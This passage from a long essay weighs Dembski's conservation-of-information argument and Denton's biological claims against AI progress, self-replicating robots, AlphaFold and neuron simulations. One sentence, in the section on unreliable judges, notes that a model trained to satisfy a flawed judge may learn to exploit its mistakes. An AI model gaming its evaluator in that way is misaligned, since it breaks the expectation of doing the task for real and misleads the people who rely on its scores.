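Games are the clearest case, because the rules determine who has won. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by training entirely on its own output. It began with the rules and no human games, made random moves at first, and learned which moves tended to lead to wins by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 and lost 6.

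Dembski discusses AlphaZero and accepts that it improves without ongoing human help. He replies that this works only because a computer can represent the game exactly and because good and bad play can be clearly measured. That is a fair description of the method's limits, but it abandons the general claim, since it allows that a system can improve without a human oracle wherever it has a reliable test. It remains unclear how many human activities supply such a test.

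Mathematics provides an example. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs, with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in Nature in November 2025, trained by trying to prove or disprove about 80 million statements in Lean. The statements came from about a million problems that people had written in ordinary language, which another model translated into many formal versions. AlphaProof found the proofs itself and learned from the ones Lean accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved.

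Language models can learn in a similar way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that had read human text but hadn't studied worked solutions in its later training. It tried mathematics and programming problems, and a program rewarded it when the final answer was right. Its score on a difficult American school competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. That May, Andrew Zhao and colleagues went further with Absolute Zero, a system in which a language model invented programming puzzles, solved them, and had its answers checked by running the programs. The system did better than comparable models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. By 2026, training on problems with checkable answers was a standard stage in building a language model.

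These language models show that a machine can keep improving after people stop supplying the solutions. But they started with human text, so they are not evidence that a machine could learn language without us.

*Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that defends Dembski's position, responds that Lean and similar programs are guardrails that keep language models from collapsing into gibberish, and that the intelligence in these programs comes from the people who wrote them. It makes the same argument about the ordinary code around Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, citing a leaked component with hundreds of explicit if–then rules.

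People wrote Lean and gave it the rules of inference, but they didn't put the proofs into it. Knowing those rules isn't enough to find a proof, just as knowing the rules of chess isn't enough to beat a champion. The programmers also finished their part before training began. If inheriting tools from other people disqualified a thinker, it would disqualify any mathematician who had learned logic from a textbook.

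A harder problem is that much of life has no automatic checker like Lean. No program can reliably tell whether a novel is good or a foreign policy is wise, and a model trained to satisfy an unreliable judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. People often have to wait years to find out whether such decisions were right, and a machine might have to wait too. Dembski's point about clear measures is strongest here, but it concerns slow and unclear feedback, which people also face.

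### Searching without a free lunch

In his most general argument, Dembski treats solving any problem as a search for a small target in a large space of possibilities. He holds that no search can produce information it didn't receive. People often connect this idea with the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientists David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

The theorem considers every possible way of assigning values to a finite set of options and gives each way equal weight. It says that all search methods then do equally well on average, provided they never look in the same place twice. Two boxes are enough to show why. Each is either empty or contains a prize, so there are four possible worlds:

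| Box A | Box B | Does opening A first find a prize at once? | Does opening B first find a prize at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | No | No |
| Empty | Prize | No | Yes |
| Prize | Empty | Yes | No |
| Prize | Prize | Yes | Yes |

Each method finds a prize on the first look in two of the four worlds, and after a second look both have opened everything. Experience doesn't help either, because if you find a prize in A, you are in one of the last two worlds, and B is empty in one and full in the other.

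If every possible world were equally likely, then, nobody could learn anything. A child who had been burned by a hundred flames would have no reason to avoid the next one. Children do learn to avoid flames, so their world must be more orderly than the average possible world. Suppose the person who fills the boxes always treats them alike, so that only the first and last worlds can occur. Once you open A, you know exactly what is in B. The theorem is correct, but it sets no limit on machines in particular, and it doesn't apply to a world in which some patterns are more likely than others.

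Dembski doesn't base his argument on the no-free-lunch theorems. In ID the Future's *Bill Dembski Reveals the Hidden Cost of Information* (2026), an episode of a Discovery Institute podcast, he says they are related to his own law but that he is careful not to conflate them with it.

### The law of conservation of information

Dembski defines information as the narrowing of possibilities. Three heads in a row is one of eight possible outcomes, and since 8 = 2³, it carries three bits. In general, an outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so less probable outcomes carry more.

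His favourite example is an Easter egg hidden in a large field. Suppose the field has 1,024 squares. A blind guess finds the egg with a probability of 1 in 1,024, which corresponds to 10 bits. Now someone who knows where it is gives a hint that narrows the search to four squares, so a guess succeeds 1 time in 4, which corresponds to 2 bits. Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks call the difference active information:

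log₂ (1/4 ÷ 1/1,024) = log₂ 256 = 8 bits.

Dembski then asks where the hint came from. It could have named any of the field's 256 blocks of four squares. A random choice would pick the right block only 1 time in 256, which accounts for exactly the 8 bits the hint supplied. Dembski calls looking for a good hint a "search for a search". *The Conservation of Information*, an early paper on his website, concludes that finding a successful search always takes at least as much information as the original search. In this example, a hint that named the exact square would require all 10 bits.

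His current version of the law is more general. He set it out in a 2025 monograph in BIO-Complexity, a journal friendly to intelligent design, and announced it on his Substack. Dembski, in *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, compares it to the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines. Both, he says, tell us what cannot happen. In ID the Future's *Why Intelligence is Necessary to Explain Nature's Functional Information* (2026), he put the law as an inequality:

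P(E) ≥ P(E | A) × P(A).

E is an improbable event, such as finding the egg, and A is an amplifier, meaning anything that makes E more probable, such as the hint. The right-hand side of the inequality is the probability that the hint is given and the egg is found. This can't exceed the total probability of finding the egg, which also includes finding it without the hint. If *p* is the probability of success without help and *q* is the probability of success given the amplifier, the amplifier has a probability of at most *p*/*q*. For the egg, that is 1/1,024 ÷ 1/4, or 1/256.

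The amplifier now needs an explanation, and so does whatever explains the amplifier. Dembski imagines a treasure hunter who visits a mapmaker's office to find the right map, and then a company that sells directions to the right filing cabinet. Most of the directions lead to the wrong map, so the hunter now has to find the right directions. Dembski applies the same reasoning to evolution, which remains his main target. *The Universe Doesn't Do Charity* (Dembski, 2026), which Mind Matters republished in April, is a popular account aimed at Darwinian naturalism. But in the January podcast he said the law also shows that AI systems can't become superintelligent by learning from themselves.

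Some of his allies use it in the same way. George Montañez, a computer scientist who has worked with Dembski, gave a talk at Cambridge in February. His *Large Language Models, Model Collapse, and the Conservation of Information* (Montanez, 2026) argues that language models are not "perpetual information machines" that produce endless correct text from finite data.

### What the law permits

The inequality is true, but it allows far more than Dembski suggests, as one of his own examples shows. Rain makes wet ground certain, so rain is an amplifier. The law correctly implies that rain can't be more probable than wet ground, which sprinklers can also cause. But rain doesn't need an intelligent source, and in some places it is common. Under the law, an amplifier must be improbable only if the event it makes more likely was improbable to begin with.

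Whether an event was improbable depends on which probabilities we use. The figure of 1 in 1,024 applies to someone who guesses blindly. If a family always hides the egg in one of the four squares around the oak tree, a child who found it there in earlier years has a 1 in 4 chance without any new hint. Dembski could ask where her knowledge came from. She got it by looking, so the information did come from outside her, from the regular behaviour of her surroundings.

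Critics of the 2025 monograph make the same objection about evolution. In *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a discussion on the Peaceful Science forum, one participant locates the information in the environment that determines which organisms survive. Another points out that physical forces weaken quickly with distance, so a small change in one part of a body usually has little effect on the rest. Similar designs therefore tend to work about equally well, and a search can progress by small improvements. It would do much worse if a design's quality were unrelated to that of similar designs, as in most of the worlds that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over. According to the same participant, Dembski replied in the monograph that some physical processes are not smooth at all, but this doesn't answer the claim that many are smooth enough.

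The forum also discusses what programmers put into a search. Dembski's monograph opens with the claim that the information an evolutionary program produces must first be programmed into it. One of the critics' test cases is the Steiner tree problem, which asks for the shortest network that joins a set of points. If three towns lie at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1 kilometre, roads along two sides total 2 kilometres, but three roads that meet in the middle total only 1.73. Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert had found places where a program's author had adjusted the code to make it work better. One participant objects that the adjustments were the same for every set of points, while the best network is different for each, so the author had supplied a good way of searching but not the answers.

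Still, a search method that suits one kind of problem will do badly on another. Chen and Díaz-Pachón (2025), in *Conserved active information*, propose a measure that adds up gains and losses over the whole search space, whereas ordinary active information measures only the gain or loss at the target. In the egg example, the hint raises the chance of each of four squares from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 4 and lowers the chances of the other 1,020 to zero, so the search is certain to fail if the hint is wrong. A learner's assumptions have to come from somewhere, and they have to fit the world it is in.

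Kurzweil could accept all of this. A machine's knowledge of the world has to come from the world. But the inequality doesn't require that the information come from people, and a thermometer or a telescope would count as an oracle in Dembski's broad sense. A robot that carried out its own experiments would receive information that no human had ever had. Under the law, a machine sealed off from everything couldn't learn today's weather, but neither could a person in the same position.

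Discovery also probably doesn't always require new information in this sense. The podcast's host, Andrew McDiarmid, quotes the physicist Léon Brillouin, who wrote in 1962 that a computer creates no new information but performs "a very valuable transformation of known information". McDiarmid also cites Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything, and Dembski replies that her point is still valid. Information theorists have a precise version of Brillouin's idea, the data processing inequality, under which processing a message cannot increase the information it contains about its source.

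A proof is such a transformation. The axioms of arithmetic already settle whether a theorem follows from them, so a mathematician who proves it adds no information of the kind these laws measure. We still call the proof a discovery because nobody knew the theorem before. Dembski himself notes that every probability in a deterministic process is 0 or 1. In such a process, his inequality gives no reason to expect a computer to fail to prove any particular theorem. Yet in January 2026 he challenged people to ask a language model for a new theorem good enough to win someone tenure. By the end of the year, AI systems had proved many new theorems, some of which settled famous open problems.

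### Human oracles

Dembski himself raises the obvious objection that if machines need oracles to be creative, people might need them too. Everything he says about machines seems to apply to a brain. It has a finite number of neurons, so its activity at any moment is a point in a space with finitely many dimensions. It learns language from other people and learns about the world through the senses. If the oracle problem rules out general intelligence in a finite physical system with outside help, it also rules out general intelligence in people.

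He could reply that human communities, apparently unlike machines, sometimes improve on what they receive. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, deaf children who shared no sign language created one at new schools in Nicaragua. Younger children learned it from older ones and made the grammar richer, which is the reverse of model collapse. But the children's need to understand one another gave them a way to test their signs. They may also have been born with abilities that favour certain kinds of grammar. Neither explanation requires anything beyond the physical world, and a machine could have versions of both the test and the abilities.

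Dembski agrees that people would face the oracle problem if they were mechanisms, but he denies that they are. He argues that physics leaves the universe open to information from outside. Quantum theory gives only probabilities for some events, such as the moment when a radioactive atom decays, and he says the theory therefore cannot exclude input from "transcendent sources". He compares people to radios, which play a symphony without composing it. He supports the comparison with reports by Einstein and the mathematician Henri Poincaré of ideas that seemed to come to them unbidden.

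In ID the Future's *Irreducible Intelligence* (2026), Dembski gives a related account, with three ways the regress of amplifiers could end: all the information was there from the start, it came about by pure luck, or it came from an irreducible intelligence, which creates information and doesn't itself need an explanation in terms of probabilities. He says that God, angels or people could fill this role. Including people fits badly with the radio analogy, since a radio only passes on what others have composed. If people create information, they don't need a signal, and if they only receive it, the regress doesn't end with them.

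Either version answers the objection, but the argument was supposed to show from mathematics and experiment that machines can't do what people do, and it now needs the premise that human minds draw on something that isn't physical. Kurzweil denies that premise, as does anyone who thinks matter and energy account for human abilities. A reader who already accepts it has a reason to doubt AGI that doesn't depend on the points about model collapse or Easter eggs.

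The premise is also hard to test. If messages changed how often quantum events occurred in the brain, physicists could in principle detect a departure from the predicted frequencies. Messages could also be present without changing the frequencies, just as a well-encrypted letter looks like random characters to anyone without the key, but physics would then provide no evidence for them.

Even if the signals were real, Dembski would have to explain why only people can receive them. Engineers already make devices that turn quantum events into random numbers, and a language model could use one to choose each word. If information enters the world through quantum events, it could enter through that machine too. Dembski says that machines are conduits for human intelligence, but he gives no physical reason why a transcendent source could reach a neuron but not a chip. He could say that God chooses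 to speak only to people, but that would be a claim about God's intentions rather than the limits of computation.

The radio analogy also gives little support to the argument from biology. Denton tried to explain the difference between people and machines by the way an organism's parts depend on one another and on the whole. But if human creativity comes from a signal, that organisation matters only if it makes reception possible, and Dembski doesn't say how regrowing a limb or producing its own proteins would help an organism receive a signal.

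## Experiments in building what organisms do

Engineers can test Denton's claims by trying to build machines that do what he said only organisms could do. The table compares his 2002 statements with the closest results so far.

| Denton's statement | Closest result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No machine replicates itself to any degree | Robots put together copies of themselves from ready-made modules | The robots didn't make the modules |
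| Machines don't change from one form into another | Robotic bars joined into flat shapes and then folded into a pyramid | A person steered them |
| Machines don't regrow lost parts | Patterns in a computer grew back after damage | The computer itself cannot heal |
| Nobody can work out the folded shape of a protein with even 100 components | AlphaFold predicted most shapes accurately | It needed thousands of shapes that people had already measured |
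| Engineers would have to specify an organic whole all at once | Programs designed new proteins and virus genomes that worked | Living cells had to make them |

### A design from the 1940s

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann designed a machine that could replicate itself, though Denton later wrote that nobody had even conceived of one. Scientific American's *Go Forth and Replicate* (2001), published a year before Denton's chapter, explains the puzzle von Neumann had to solve. Suppose an architect draws a perfect blueprint of her own studio. The blueprint is in the studio, so it has to include a small picture of itself, which has to include a smaller one, and so on forever. A machine that builds a copy of itself from a complete self-description seems to face the same regress.

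Von Neumann avoided the regress by using the description twice. His machine has a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes, and a copier, which duplicates a description without reading it. Call the two together *D*, and let *d* be a description of *D*. The constructor reads *d* and builds a second *D*. The copier then makes a second *d*, and the machine attaches it to the new *D*:

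*D* with *d* → *D* with *d*, plus a new *D* with a new *d*.

The description doesn't have to describe itself because it can be copied without being interpreted. In the architect's case, the blueprint would include a plan for a photocopier, and the builders would copy the blueprint after finishing the new studio. Cells also read their DNA to make proteins and copy it without reading it for their offspring. Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

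John von Neumann specified his self-reproducing machine in a cellular automaton, a grid of squares that all follow the same rule. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its neighbours. The machine was so large that nobody published a complete working version until 1995, when Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published one that used a slightly different rule. Their version's body fills 6,329 squares and its description of itself fills another 145,315, and it takes 63 billion steps to make a copy.

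In 1980 a NASA team proposed a factory on the moon that would copy itself out of local materials, although the proposal was far from a design that anyone could build. Denton's statement about what people had conceived is therefore wrong even if he discounts machines built on a grid, where a new part is just a square that changes state and nothing needs fuel or raw materials.

### Copies from ready-made parts

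In his reply to Denton, Kurzweil pointed to software that replicates. Thomas Ray's system, Tierra, started with a program of 80 instructions that copied itself into free computer memory. Random errors produced variants, including parasites of only 45 instructions. These parasites had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead.

Physical replicators are older than Tierra. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger made plywood blocks with hooks. When they shook a row of loose blocks, nothing happened. If they first added two blocks hooked together in a particular way, the pair tilted its neighbours so that they hooked together in the same way. The blocks replicated only to a very slight degree, but Denton had denied even that degree of replication.

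Later experiments used robots. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, a review article, describes a Lego robot that followed lines on the ground and assembled a working copy of itself from four ready-made sections. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005), published in Nature, describes the best-known example, a robot from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University. The robot is a stack of cubes about 10 centimetres wide. Each cube can swivel along a diagonal and grip other cubes with electromagnets.

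A robot made of four stacked cubes copied itself by bending over, setting one of its own cubes on the table, and adding cubes from feeding stations to the new stack. The robot couldn't reach over another of the same height, so the unfinished copy had to help by standing itself up. The process took two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. The university's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), quotes the team's conclusion that mechanical self-reproduction is "possible and not unique to biology". It also reports that the robot drew its power from the table and could do nothing useful except copy itself.

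An obvious objection is that people supplied the cubes. Lipson replied that replication is a matter of degree and always depends on surroundings, since rabbits replicate well in a forest but not at all in deep space. Animals also need ready-made parts. People cannot make nine of the amino acids in their proteins and have to get them from food. But an amino acid has only a couple of dozen atoms, whereas each cube contains a motor and a computer, so feeding the robot cubes is more like giving an animal finished organs.

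Twenty years later, robots still depend on ready-made modules. In *Robotic Budding*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one type of folding module with magnets at its ends. Three modules make a body they call a trilobite, and five make a seal. A parent seal collected five loose modules one at a time, the modules folded up into a second seal, and the two separated. This is an advance on the feeding stations because the modules lay scattered about, but also a step back because a person steered the parent to each one. Zhang and colleagues report one success with each body and have not yet tested whether the offspring can make copies of their own.

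Making parts is a different problem from assembling them. The RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer started developing in 2005, can print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. It can't print its motors or chips, and a person has to assemble the copy. The Cornell robot can assemble its parts but can't make them. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* notes that self-assembly is one of many processes a fully self-constructing machine would need. No machine yet makes all its own parts from raw materials, as a bacterium does.

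### Copying oneself and being copied

There is also some doubt about whether these robots copy themselves. A photocopied page multiplies too, but the photocopier makes the copies. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, proposes distinguishing self-reproduction from this kind of copying by interfering with the parent. A true self-reproducer has a code and a machine. Its offspring inherit changes to the code but not to the machine, because the code directs the building of a new machine. If the machine is removed, nothing copies the code.

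A bacterium meets these conditions. Its offspring inherit a mutation in its DNA, but not damage to one of its proteins. Doubrovinski wrote the definition for cellular automata, where it rules out a trivial grid in which every live square makes its neighbours live. He has shown that it includes von Neumann's machine only if further assumptions hold.

The Cornell robot would probably fail such a test. Its cubes come from the feeding stations with the whole replication program already installed, so if an engineer rewrote the parent's program, the new robot would still run the old one. The Lego robot has the same problem because its copy's controller also comes with the program installed. Both robots pass on an arrangement of parts but no code, which matters for evolution because their offspring can't inherit an improved program.

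In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, including Levin and Bongard, produced a stranger kind of replication with living tissue. They let stem cells from frog embryos clump into spheres of about 3,000 cells, which grew tiny beating hairs and began to swim. They then put 12 spheres in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. The swimming spheres pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming spheres within five days. Loose cells never formed new spheres when there were no spheres in the dish to push them together.

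The researchers moved the offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells to see whether they would do the same. In four trials out of five, replication stopped after one generation, and in the fifth it stopped after two. The offspring got smaller with each generation until they could no longer swim. An evolutionary program then tested body shapes in simulation and selected a C shape, which traps cells in its opening. Parents that the team sculpted into this shape produced three generations on average and four at most.

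It's hard to say which side this supports. The assemblies are machines in Kurzweil's sense, at least when people and a program have chosen their shape. But frog cells already do everything difficult involved, such as sticking together and growing hairs. The assemblies are also poor self-reproducers by Doubrovinski's standard, because the offspring get their DNA from the loose cells rather than the parents, and the C-shaped parents had round offspring.

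### Patterns and robots that repair themselves

Engineers had built self-repairing circuits before Denton's chapter appeared. Scientific American describes a stopwatch by Daniel Mange's team in Switzerland that ran on 12 small identical processors, four to display the digits and eight as spares. Each processor held the whole program, much as every cell in a body carries the same genes, and worked out its task from its position. If a visitor pressed the "kill" button on one processor, its right-hand neighbour took over its task, the next processor took over the neighbour's, and so on until a spare joined in. The stopwatch could survive up to eight kills, but it did not grow new processors.

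Neural cellular automata come closer to regrowth. Alexander Mordvintsev, a researcher at Google, introduced them with three colleagues in 2020. Each cell in the grid holds a list of numbers, some for its colour and some as a hidden memory. A small neural network with about 8,000 weights, the same in every cell, looks at the cell and its neighbours and updates the numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’* (2025) describes the training:

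1. Start with one live cell and run the network for dozens of steps or more.
2. Compare the resulting pattern with a target, such as a picture of a lizard.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and start again.

After training, a virtual lizard grows from a single cell, and if someone erases part of it, the missing part grows back. Mordvintsev first noticed this in a pair of virtual butterflies, one of which regrew a wing although he hadn't trained it to. In other cases, he damaged the patterns during training so that the network would learn to repair them. One system that he trained to protect its eyes sometimes grew a third eye.

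Neural cellular automata show how half a machine can become a whole one, which Driesch had argued was impossible. No cell has a map of the lizard, and each responds only to its neighbours, so the remaining cells can rebuild what is missing. However, *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports that automata trained to regrow damaged textures recovered less reliably as the damaged area got larger. The computer scientist Ken Stanley also pointed out to Quanta Magazine that natural evolution never had a target picture to work towards. And the lizard is only a coloured pattern computed by a chip, so neither would grow back if the chip broke.

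Moreno, Faina and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery*, put such a network into physical bricks. Each brick had its own processor and could communicate only with the bricks it touched. When people stacked up to 197 of them into a plane, a guitar, a boat or a table, all the bricks classified the shape correctly in about 70 seconds. They misclassified a smaller table as a chair. One dead brick in the guitar's neck could easily cause an error by cutting off communication between the two ends. A related network located missing pieces with more than 90 percent accuracy, but the bricks can't move, so someone has to put the missing ones back.

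Lipson's group, now at Columbia University, has made robots that replace their own parts. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Metabolism*, used robotic bars that can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres, with a magnet at each end. Three bars joined into a triangle and three more into a star. The triangle and the star then combined into a diamond with a tail, which folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66 percent faster down a gentle slope. In another trial, it dropped a bar that was simulating a flat battery and picked up a replacement.

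Denton had asked readers to imagine televisions changing form, and this is a modest version of such a change. An operator controlled every physical experiment from a keyboard, whereas a newt regrows a leg without an operator and makes it out of food. The folding worked only after the team had adjusted the course over 37 attempts. In 2,000 simulated runs in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes, the diamond with a tail appeared 44 percent of the time, but the pyramid never did.

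### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

Denton was right in 2002 that nobody could reliably predict how a protein folds. He also correctly identified the obstacle, which is that a program can't work out the segments separately and then join them.

AlphaFold processes the whole chain at once. It starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species, which often have the same shape even though many of their amino acids differ. Suppose positions 10 and 60 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that puts a bigger amino acid at 10 may disrupt the fold unless the one at 60 is replaced by a smaller one. If the two positions tend to change together across hundreds of species, they are probably close together in the folded protein.

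The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions and revises it repeatedly. Each entry has to be consistent with the others. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be very far from C. A later part of the network turns the table into coordinates in space, and the program feeds the result back in for several more rounds. The network learned the rules for all these revisions from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over half a century.

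In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold in a contest known as CASP, in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The score is based on how many amino acids are close to their true positions. It averages the percentages that fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. If those percentages are 78, 94, 98 and 100, the score is

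(78 + 94 + 98 + 100) ÷ 4 = 92.5.

AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, and scientists regard anything above about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, those with no similar known structure, its median was 87.

Both sides can claim this result. Denton's defenders can say that it confirms his account of proteins, because the program succeeded by treating the chain as a whole. The program also relied on measured structures and on the traces that evolution had left in related proteins, and it is less accurate when a protein has few known relatives. Kurzweil can say that a machine handled the kind of interdependence that Denton thought machines couldn't.

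Anfinsen's finding that chemical forces are enough to fold a protein still holds, even though AlphaFold needs examples. In 2011, Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues simulated the forces between the atoms of 12 small proteins, each 10 to 80 amino acids long. All 12 folded into roughly the right shape, and the simulation learned nothing from known structures. This method was far too slow for most proteins, so AlphaFold relies on examples more because simulating the physics takes so much computation than because physics doesn't determine the shape.

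### Designed proteins and viruses

Designing a protein reverses the problem, because the designer starts with a shape and looks for a chain that will fold into it. In 2003, a year after Denton's chapter, Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues announced Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. Their program alternated between choosing amino acids to suit a sketch of the shape and adjusting the shape to suit the amino acids, until the two fitted. Bacteria made the protein, and its measured shape differed from the design by only about 1.2 ångströms on average. The team had specified the whole at once, as Denton said engineers would have to do, although the protein did nothing except hold its shape.

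Working enzymes took longer. In 2008 Baker's group designed enzymes for the Kemp elimination, a simple test reaction for which no natural enzyme was known. They built the new active sites into existing natural proteins, and 8 of the 59 designs worked, all weakly. They then improved one more than 200-fold through rounds of mutation and selection in the laboratory. In 2025 Dina Listov and colleagues designed enzymes for the same reaction that needed no such improvement. The best was about as efficient as a typical natural enzyme and differed from every known natural protein at more than 140 positions. Engineers can now design some organic wholes without using evolution to improve them afterwards, though a single reaction is a small part of what a cell does.

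A virus is a harder test, because its proteins have to work together. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues designed new viruses with a genome language model, which learns to predict the next letter of DNA as other language models predict the next word. Their template was ΦX174, a virus that infects bacteria and has only 5,386 letters and 11 genes. Some of the genes overlap, so one change can affect two proteins. The team gave the model extra training on about 15,000 related genomes and had it write thousands of new ones. They chose 302 to test and assembled 285. Sixteen produced working viruses, some of which outcompeted ΦX174. One used a protein from a distant relative to pack its DNA.

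A success rate of about 1 in 18 is high for changes on this scale. But the model had thousands of natural examples to learn from, and people filtered its output for genomes likely to infect the right bacterium. The new viruses also can't reproduce without a bacterium to read the genome, make the proteins and supply the raw materials. Similarly, the synthetic genome that Craig Venter's team put into a bacterium in 2010 needed an existing cell to start it up. Machines can now write new versions of what von Neumann called the description, but existing cells still have to serve as the constructor.

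### Replication without reasoning

These experiments are not direct evidence about whether machines can think, because replication and reasoning can occur separately, as bacteria and calculators show. A robot that built its own body from sand and ore would remove Denton's best remaining contrast between organisms and machines, but it would not bring Kurzweil any closer to a machine that reasons.

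A defender of Denton could answer that these experiments copy the signs of self-production without achieving it. A fair test, which nobody can run yet, would compare two machines with the same programming and experience, one of which had to make and maintain all its own parts. If the self-producing machine did better at unfamiliar problems, the argument from biology would have its first direct support.

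There is a little evidence that growing patterns can help with reasoning. In 2024, according to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Sebastian Risi and his colleagues gave a neural cellular automaton a memory for storing a picture dot by dot. It memorised the picture in calm conditions, but when the researchers added random disturbances, it learned general skills such as drawing lines, which helped it learn new pictures faster. Stefano Nichele's team has also tried such automata on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Each cell has access to only part of the puzzle, so the automaton has to learn a process that produces the answer rather than memorise it.

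That is an advantage, but it comes from noise and limited communication between cells, and a programmer can add both to ordinary software. Other approaches can solve the puzzles too. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model that doesn't grow or repair anything, scored 76 percent on the first version of the same benchmark.

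## Experiments in simulating neurons, cells and brains

Dembski denies that engineers who can't build a machine to do what an organism does could simulate the organism instead. He calls even single neurons "beyond the simulating powers of any computers we know or can envision", and says a neuron's behavior will soon diverge from that of any machine. He also says there is no evidence that computers can adequately simulate cells or whole organisms. He describes both as nonlinear dynamical systems, which change over time and whose responses are not proportional to their causes.

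### Equations for a neuron

A resting neuron is about 65 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) more negative inside than outside. If incoming signals raise the voltage far enough, channels in the membrane open and sodium rushes in, which drives the voltage up sharply. The sodium channels then close and potassium flows out, which brings the voltage back down. This spike lasts a millisecond or two and travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre.

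In 1952 the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the process with an equation for the voltage *V*:

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − sodium current − potassium current − leak current.

*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge and *I* is the current coming in. The potassium current is *g* *n*⁴ (*V* − *E*), where *g* is the conductance when every potassium channel is open and *E* is the voltage at which potassium stops flowing. Each channel behaves as if it had four gates that must all be open, and *n* is the probability that a given gate is open. When *n* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of channels that conduct rises from 6 to 66 percent. The sodium current has a similar formula, and three more equations describe how the voltage opens and closes the gates.

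Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to currents they had measured in a squid's giant axon while holding its voltage steady. Huxley then used a hand-cranked calculator to work out what would happen if the voltage could change freely. The equations produced a realistic spike that travelled at 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 in the real axon.

A squid's axon is a simple tube, whereas a neuron in the cerebral cortex receives signals at thousands of synapses on branching fibres called dendrites. Around 1960 the neuroscientist Wilfrid Rall worked out how to model these branches. The modeller divides the neuron into short compartments, each with its own voltage and channels, and lets current flow between neighbouring compartments. A detailed model of one cortical neuron can have thousands of equations that a computer must solve together.

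### Networks that imitate a neuron

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large a neural network must be to reproduce the output of a compartmental model of a neuron. They used a model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron with a long branching dendrite, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed random signals to the model's synapses and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the same signals.

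A network with seven layers of 128 units accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it rated the right one as more likely to contain the spike 99.1 percent of the time. It also ran several orders of magnitude faster than the original model. The spike score makes the network look slightly better than it is, because most milliseconds contain no spike. Even if the network wrongly predicted a spike in only one of every 500 milliseconds, it would add two false spikes a second.

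The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are required. It attributes this depth to NMDA receptors, which pass more current when the membrane around them is already active, so nearby synapses amplify one another. Without these receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

These results support Denton's 1998 remark about the richness of single neurons. The researchers' institute estimates in ELSC's *In the Spotlight* that matching one cortical neuron takes 600 to 900 simple artificial neurons, which bears on Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that human neurons are even harder to imitate than rat neurons. But the networks had to be so large partly because of their type. *The Expressive Leaky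 Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a more suitable design that accurately imitated a detailed layer 5 model with only 8,104 adjustable parameters.

However, the target in all this work was a model, so even a network that copied it perfectly would lack whatever the model leaves out, such as the way real synapses change with experience. Tests on living cells are therefore more informative. In 2006 Renaud Jolivet and colleagues injected fluctuating currents into 24 layer 5 neurons from rats. When the currents fluctuated strongly, a very simple model predicted up to 75 percent of the spikes to within 2 milliseconds. They injected the current into the cell body, so the experiment didn't test what the dendrites do with thousands of separate signals.

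Dembski's claim is false if "simulate" means predicting a neuron's spikes fairly well over short periods. But no one has shown that a model can match a living neuron through months of learning and chemical change.

### A whole bacterium

Dembski's claim about cells has also been tested directly. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated the full life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome biologists had reduced to fewer than 500 genes. The simulated cell took in nutrients, made proteins, copied its DNA, grew and divided.

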